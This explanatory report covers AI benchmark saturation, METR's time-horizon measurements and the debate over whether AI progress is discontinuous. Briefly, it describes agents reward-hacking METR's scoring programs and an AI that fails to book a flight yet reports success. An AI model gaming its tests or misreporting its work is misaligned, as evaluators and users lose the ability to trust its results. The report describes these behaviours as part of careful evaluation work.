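# AI benchmark scores, task-length trends and real-world impact as evidence of discontinuity

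## The question in dispute

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly by testing AI systems. One measure is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. The tasks may be exam questions in chemistry or law, or software bugs to fix. Scores have risen fast enough to make new benchmarks harder to design. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion among the research group's staff, one contributor recalls a time when it was almost too easy to write a benchmark on which models started at zero. Finding one that the best models have not already mastered now takes some cleverness. A second measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which evaluators predict that an AI will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. For the best models, the time horizon has been doubling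 every few months.

Many of the newer tests concern agents, which are AI models that have tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and work through a task in many steps. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which a person had to fix.

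That result shows a capability, meaning something a system can do when somebody sets it the task. Deployment is a separate step, in which a company puts the system into a product that people can use. Diffusion is slower and broader than deployment, since it includes the changes that people and organisations make to use a technology well. A benchmark score is evidence about capability, and even there it is imperfect. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a deployed system can do, because they favour tasks that are easy to specify exactly, easy to grade automatically and cheap to run.

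AI systems are scoring higher on benchmarks and completing longer tasks. The dispute is over how much these trends show about AI's effects in the world, and in particular whether they are early evidence that AI will depart from the pattern of earlier technologies.

### The normal-technology thesis

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to transform the economy. They expect the transformation to take decades, because AI methods, applications and adoption advance on different timescales and each has its own speed limits.

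The scheme comes from the study of how earlier innovations spread. Jotwell, an online law journal, published a review of the two authors' work that illustrates the scheme with legal research. A developer who trains the next large language model has made an invention, and a firm that builds a better research tool on top of the model has made an innovation. Diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool, which the invention does not guarantee.

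Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are useful for measuring progress in methods, the first step, but complain that people keep treating them as measures of progress in applications. For example, people take a model's high score on the bar exam as evidence that it could practise law.

Five months later Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restated the thesis as a claim about causes. A long causal chain runs from an increase in capability to an effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and developing it produces neither, so individuals, firms and governments have many points along the way at which to shape the outcome. The guide also splits each half of the chain in two. Development divides into models and products. Diffusion divides into the learning that individual users must do and the changes in organisations and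 law that often need collective action. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* pair each of the four stages with the kind of evidence that bears on it:

| Stage | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Developers build better models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | Companies turn models into usable tools | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool |
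| Early adoption | Individuals learn to use the tools | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Economic indicators |

One of the guide's own examples shows how large the gap between neighbouring stages can be. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, in ChatGPT for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then introduced a switch that chose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. The capability had been available but largely unused, which supports the thesis. But a single product change ended the delay, which shows that some gaps in the chain can close quickly once a company decides to close them.

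In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say the thesis is that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, not that AI progress will stall. They add that neither a disappointing model release nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's mind about it. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected capabilities to improve quickly, and expected the pace of human and organisational change to be the main limit on how quickly those capabilities have effects. A steep benchmark curve therefore does not count against the thesis as its proponents understand it, and critics may fairly ask what evidence would.

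One possible source of discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own development. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts, but they allowed that they could be wrong about self-improvement and that it might produce "some discontinuities in impact". Narayanan (2026) gave this qualification more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference. He defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", with self-improvement as the example. Because the framework depends on that condition, someone still needs to track AI capabilities.

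### The opposing view

People on the other side accept that there is a chain but stress that its first link changes before the rest. They argue that anyone who waits for effects to show up in economic statistics will learn what is happening late, possibly too late to do much about it. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, worried that AI companies would use their best systems for AI research and put only modest effort into products. Everyone else would then see little effect for a while, followed by a great deal within a few years. Cotra also distinguished the last job that AI takes over from the first serious harm that it makes possible. The last job depends on the most cautious adopters in medicine and law, but the harm could come before they act, since regulation does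 not hold back people who mean to break it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which the automation of AI research leads to superintelligence, takes a similar view. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the normal-technology essay, disputes six of the essay's theses, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread.

Narayanan replied to Cotra that people who want costly precautions should propose a continuous measure that others can observe and that is tied to the real world. Cotra offered the example of outsiders being able to see staff inside AI companies rapidly handing over procurement decisions, large sums of money and the work of team leaders to AI systems. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence and would substantially change his views. He said that it would also be a big shift if a general-purpose assistant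 worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sending emails and booking flights well enough that people wanted to use it. Cotra and Narayanan therefore agree that some evidence can arrive before wide economic impact, though neither of these examples is a benchmark score.

### Three meanings of discontinuity

Much of the argument turns on the word "discontinuity", which people use for at least three different things.

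A discontinuity can mean a jump in a capability measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a survey of historical technologies, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. The definition is meant for cases like the steamship Great Eastern, which seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Time horizons can be measured the same way. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a model whose horizon is *k* times the trend value has arrived *d* × log₂(*k*) months early. With a doubling time of six months, a model at eight times the trend is three doublings, or 18 months, early.

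AI Impacts calls a jump equal to 10 to 100 years of progress "moderate". At a six-month doubling time, ten years of progress is 20 doublings, so a model would have to beat the trend about a millionfold to qualify. When a trend is already this fast, the absence of such jumps is weak evidence that nothing unusual is happening.

Discontinuity can also mean a faster trend, in which the doubling time shortens without any single model leaping ahead. Suppose the doubling time falls from eight months to four. After a year the horizon has grown eightfold, compared with about 2.8-fold under the old trend, and the best model is a year ahead of the old schedule. An observer with only a single measurement at that point could not tell whether the trend had sped up or one model had jumped ahead. Distinguishing the two requires measurements of several models in between, which is one reason why claims of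 acceleration tend to be shaky when they are new.

Finally, "discontinuity" can mean a break in real-world impact, such as a marked change in the growth of output or in employment. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat a qualitative change in the growth rate of GDP as a reasonable proxy. By that standard, the industrial revolution was a break but the internet was not, even though it changed how nearly everybody works.

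A steady exponential is none of these by itself. Each new model lands where extrapolation predicted, so there is no jump, and the doubling time stays the same, so the trend has not sped up. The absolute gains do grow, from one extra hour at one doubling to 64 extra hours six doublings later. On a chart with a linear axis, the line therefore seems to turn sharply upward just before the present, whatever year the chart is drawn. On a logarithmic axis, the same data form a straight line. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises readers to check a benchmark's units before interpreting the shape of its curve.

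Faster-than-exponential growth can also follow a single trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of world GDP over the past 10,000 years, which fits a hyperbola, a curve on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The curve can be called continuous, because one formula covers all of it, or discontinuous, because on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution appears suddenly. The essay settles on "continuous, but fast". When the doubling time is constant, as in exponential growth, the doublings don't get shorter at all.

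The vertical axis of a time-horizon chart shows hours of test tasks, and inferring effects on wages or output from it takes further steps. Smooth progress in capability could still cause an abrupt change in the world. If automating a piece of work is worth nothing until an AI can do all of it reliably, the value may appear quite suddenly when a steady trend crosses that point. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that general intelligence is such a point for the economy as a whole, because firms would still have to build products and reorganise. They accept that thresholds exist in particular domains. In their guide they describe plans for an early-warning system to detect when agents cross these thresholds, which they call necessary but not always sufficient for impact. The disagreement is more about how many thresholds there are, and how much remains to be done once an AI has crossed one, than about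 the shape of any curve.

### Common ground

In July 2025 several of the people involved spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the magazine Asterisk published that November.

Both camps expect most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, meaning that AI systems will match or beat human experts on all their tasks. They think this could happen by 2027 or 2028 for every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These include question-answering tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and agent tests such as SWE-Bench, which uses real software faults. They also think a single system might saturate all of these benchmarks without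 special tuning for each one.

Both camps also expect AI to go on failing at ordinary things. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a standard website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but will not send the customer to London by accident. An AI might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then report success. The authors put this down mainly to the long tail of rare errors: a system can do well on average and still do far worse than any person in its worst cases. They expect high scores on benchmark versions of such chores all the same. (To say that one would not be surprised by a failure is, of course, weaker than predicting it.)

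If both camps expect AI systems to saturate benchmarks and still make mistakes with bookings, then seeing both happen does little to show which camp is right. The Asterisk article reaches a similar conclusion and calls for new metrics that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

The authors disagree about how to read the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they do not measure well what they are said to measure. In their view, a superhuman score on SWE-Bench would not imply that AI could start replacing software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, the *AI 2027* authors who took part, agree that the gap between score and usefulness is important but think it is smaller. They cite two test suites in particular, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.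 They expect the remaining unreliability to go away plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

*AI 2027* does not predict a jump either. The Asterisk article describes the progress it forecasts as continuous but rapid, with a dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. In the terms above, *AI 2027* forecasts a faster trend in capability and, as a result, a break in impact. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both steps. They expect the need for real-world data to hold back the acceleration, and slow adoption to spread out any effects it has.

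## How the length of task an AI can complete is measured

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains that single benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare an early language model such as GPT-2 with a much later one such as o1, so the researchers wanted one scale that could cover both. The harder tasks used for the measure come from RE-Bench and HCAST, the test suites that *AI 2027* cites as evidence about the automation of AI research.

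Kwa and colleagues borrowed from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities. Exam designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from people's answers to it. The researchers instead measured a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to complete it, and used that time to predict whether an AI would succeed.

### Choosing the tasks

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench and are machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 for the suite. Each is a single step that takes between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR needed these short tasks to place models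 from before 2023 on the scale, because those models could do little else.

Some examples from the paper give a sense of the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
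| 8 hours | Write graphics-processor code to make a trading-simulation tool about 30 times faster |

Kwa and colleagues reckon that tasks start to look like projects somebody might pay for at a length of about one hour.

Each task consists of instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. If a task allows partial scores, METR sets a threshold for passing. Every task can be done by typing commands in a text terminal. METR designed HCAST to reflect realistic work and did not seek out the tasks that current models find hardest, whereas the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were filtered against the best models of the day. METR keeps most of the tasks private to prevent developers from training on them, by accident or on purpose.

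The tasks are also self-contained and need far less background knowledge than typical work within a larger project. This makes the comparison between people and agents fair, but it affects what the resulting hours mean.

### Timing people

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The 2025 paper used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of the 558 attempts in the group that includes the HCAST tasks, only 286 succeeded.

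METR counts only the successful attempts towards a task's length. It takes the geometric mean of their times, which means multiplying the *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, the ordinary average is about 3.7 hours, but the geometric mean is about 2.5, because the slow attempt pulls it up less. The geometric mean suits a scale on which ratios matter, since someone who takes four times as long as usual exactly cancels someone who takes a quarter as long.

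For some tasks METR has no reliable human time, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for quality. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that it changes the horizons a good deal but the doubling time by less than 10%.

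### Running the agents

To do these tasks, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. METR describes its routine in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its measurements. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures caused more by the set-up than by the model. Then they move to a separate, larger set of test tasks.

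The agent there makes six independent attempts at each task, while METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) gives eight as the typical number. Each attempt can run for many steps until it reaches a limit on time or tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks turn out to need repair.

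METR spends part of that time checking for cheating. Agents sometimes find a way to get a good score from the scoring program without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, with keyword searches and by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. The staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens to work with, since a low token limit might explain a failure.

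### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a success rate for each task. For each model it fits a curve that predicts the probability *P* of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1, so the probability of success is one half whatever the value of *b*. The value of *b* sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of failure are (t/h)^b, so if *b* is 1, a task twice as long has twice the odds of failure. METR writes the same function as a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, with *b* as its slope.

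For each model, METR fits the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Some tasks are near-duplicates. HCAST, for example, has a family of crossword tasks that differ in grid size, and an agent that completes one will probably complete another. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a lone task instead of 16 times as much.

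Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For a rate of 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Take a model with *h* = 16 hours and *b* = 0.86. Its 80% horizon is 16 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 3.2 hours. The whole curve for this model looks like this:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
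| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 16 hours. It fails about one in twelve tasks that would take a person an hour, and it still has nearly a one-in-three chance of completing one that would take a working week.

The slope in this example is illustrative but realistic. It makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. Individual models can depart from that ratio. In March 2026, METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little more than one hour.

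Many employers would want a success rate of around 99%. For the model in the example, the formula gives a 99% horizon of just under five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. It expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons.

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by resampling. It draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times shows how much the horizon might have changed with a different but similar set of tasks. Two models usually face the same tasks, so overlapping intervals alone do not mean that the models are equally good. The intervals also don't account for the possibility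 that the curve has the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

### What the hours mean

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review thinks people have often misinterpreted METR's chart because its measures are complex. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human 16 hours, which is a measure of their difficulty. Perhaps the easiest mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run for days on an easy task without having a long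 horizon.

METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

The time horizon applies to the kinds of task in the suite, which are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do half of all jobs, or half of what people do in a working day. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that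 no program can score, and the agents METR tests do worse on messier tasks.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, work that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half. METR's chart therefore doesn't directly show how much of its experienced engineers' time a firm could replace with an agent.

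The 50% is an average across tasks, so it doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original suite was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped with only some of the tasks it failed.

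### From horizons to a doubling time

To get the trend, METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Doubling every 7 months is about 3.3-fold growth a year, and doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives similar rates of about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold more recently.

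An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues used this to argue that their forecast would roughly hold even if all their measurements were off by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so such an error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by just under two years if the doubling time is seven months, and by one year if it is 3.6 months. The faster the trend, the less an error in the absolute hours affects the forecast, though it still matters a great deal for judging what a model can do today.

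### The results so far

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The researchers found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. If the trend since 2019 continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

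METR kept testing more models through 2025, and the suite began to run short of tasks the models could not do. In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 tasks, many of them confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and added 73, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

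METR also measured 14 of its models again. These are some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

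The extra long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably, though its upper end was still more than twice the central estimate. The revision also tilted the trend line, since the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up. The doubling time depends on the suite and on the year in which the fit begins:

| Period | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
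| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is nearer six and a half. The figure for the new suite reuses the old measurements for models from before 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would account for some of the change between the columns. But the doubling time gets shorter down both columns, including the old suite's, so the new tasks cannot be the whole reason for the apparent acceleration.

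This bears on whether AI capability has gone through a discontinuity, in the sense of a faster trend. In January 2026 the evidence leaned towards yes, but it came from a small number of recent models whose estimates had wide uncertainty intervals. Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, was unsure at the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recalls calculating that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raising the forecast to 24 hours in case the recent pace was the true one. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours.

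Within weeks Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That was more than double the horizon of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The estimate includes a correction from March 3, when METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but concluded within two months of making the forecast that the forecast had been much too conservative.

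An interval that wide suggests that the suite had nearly saturated. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 failed few. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR noted that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less and that it would have to build much longer ones. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements "above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". For a while, the chart could show that the leading models had passed a certain task length, but not by how much.

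The longer tasks arrived on November 20, 2026, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original, as well as open-ended ones that call for judgment, where models remain weaker. On the long tasks the exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. (Both articles say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The 2025 paper said seven. Four is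 close to the rate since 2023 on the January 2026 suite.)

A rough calculation shows that these two results are consistent. If the working week is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is 48 times the 50 minutes reported in March 2025, or about 5.6 doublings. Over the 20 months between the two publications, that is one doubling every 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about six hours by now. Cotra had given a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed roughly 40 hours by the end of the year.

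The case for a faster trend in capability, at least on software tasks with a clear test of success, is a good deal stronger than it was at the start of 2026. The two horizons compared here, six hours and 40 hours, come from different task suites, and the January revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But that rise equals only about two months of progress at the current rate, while the second horizon is nearly seven times the first. The tasks would have to have changed far more than they did in January to explain that difference.

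It also helps explain why measurement is getting harder. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches a full working month in a little over seven months, in mid-2027, well before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast. To time people on tasks that long, METR would have to pay each person for at least a month's work, and some of them would fail the task.

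## How much of the task-length trend depends on method

METR's chart could be wrong about models' horizons or about how quickly those horizons double. An error that is the same at every task length affects only the horizons. The doubling time changes only if the error grows or shrinks as tasks get longer, because the newest models' horizons depend on much longer tasks than the older models' do.

Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in a year, which is four doublings, or one every three months. If METR had estimated the long tasks at twice their true length but the short ones correctly, the real rise would be from one hour to eight, which is three doublings, or one every four months.

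### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it often estimates that time from only a few successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty in a November 2026 robustness check, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's times, which could arise if METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow. This moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress.

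Another problem is that METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who wrote one of the tasks, points out that testers could drop a task if they were making no progress, and that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. If only the quickest people finish a hard task, their average time will underestimate its length. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, defends leaving them out in a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026). He says testers often failed for reasons unrelated to how long the task takes.

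METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which is the one bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that could change the doubling time. A hard task that took a very good engineer four hours might take a typical tester eight. If so, METR has underestimated the length of the long tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

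Random errors probably push the other way. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Alexander Barry, METR, March 2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR staff estimate a length without timing anyone, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that METR lists as longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Correcting for this hardly changes the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between seven and nine. Barry warns that the size of the correction is very uncertain. Even a cut to seven hours would undo less than one doubling, but the correction does make the recent end of the trend line less steep.

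The estimated lengths matter most for the longest tasks, because in January 2026 METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 longest. Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has systematically over- or underestimated the lengths of long tasks, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. This is the kind of error in the example above, and measuring the short tasks more carefully would not fix it.

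### The choice of tasks

Barry considers the mix of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. The roughly 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, so the results depend a good deal on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

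The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can change the result. About 15% of the suite is public. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the RE-Bench research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of these, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate.

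The choice of tasks can also affect the growth rate. METR's revision of the suite in January shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by about a fifth. Each of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times had less than half that effect. Still, the new estimate of 131 days is just inside METR's interval of 129 to 211 days for the original estimate.

The shape of the fitted curve matters less for the trend. Barry tried about ten alternatives to METR's logistic curve, and reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post, notes that many different curves still produce the exponential trend.

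Changing the definition of the horizon can greatly change the doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. By that measure the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This is partly because the new horizon is the point where the AI's success curve crosses the human one, and when two curves run close together, a small shift in either can move their crossing point a long way. The shorter doubling time is not evidence that ability is growing three times as fast, though the measure is a reasonable way to estimate when AI will match people on tasks of every length.

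### Unequal steps in difficulty

METR's curve also assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step for an AI as one from 30 minutes to five hours. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian published a re-analysis of METR's data, with 228 tasks and 26 AIs, that drops this assumption. Their main model uses item response theory, a standard method in exam design, to estimate each task's difficulty and each AI's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. It allows difficulty to rise by different amounts for each tenfold increase in human time.

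The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. An AI that can manage three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to manage 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to five hours. To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted their models to the rest and predicted the outcomes on the tasks set aside. Their models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era AIs, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the methods give nearly the same results.

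*BRIDGE* (2026), which uses a similar model, fitted a straight line to METR's tasks and found that the time humans take accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. The two results are compatible because the flat stretch covers fewer than four of the nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours, so a straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong in that stretch.

Because of the flat stretch, time horizons would grow faster while models crossed from 2 minutes to 30, even if AI ability improved at a steady pace, and their growth would then slow again. Most of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in that range, so a burst of growth confined to them would be poor evidence that ability was improving faster. *METR Time Horizons* adds that METR's first suggestion, in 2025, that progress had sped up in 2024 rested on only six data points.

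METR's published horizons avoid most of this problem, more or less by accident, because METR's method draws a straight line through the flat stretch and so smooths over the sudden jump in hours. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's horizons with their own ability scores and, after rescaling, found an almost perfect match (an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be exact). METR's horizons matched those scores more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. So METR's chart may be a good chart of ability with somewhat misleading units on its axis. If so, the flat stretch does not explain the chart's acceleration. It also cannot explain the rise from about one hour in early 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, because all of that growth took place above 30 minutes.

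The re-analysis leaves open what happens above 30 hours, where METR had no tasks at the time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for longer tasks to continue the straight line, and think another flat or steep stretch is quite plausible. The latest horizons depend on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. If a 40-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a 20-hour one, the most recent doubling required less progress than the earlier ones.

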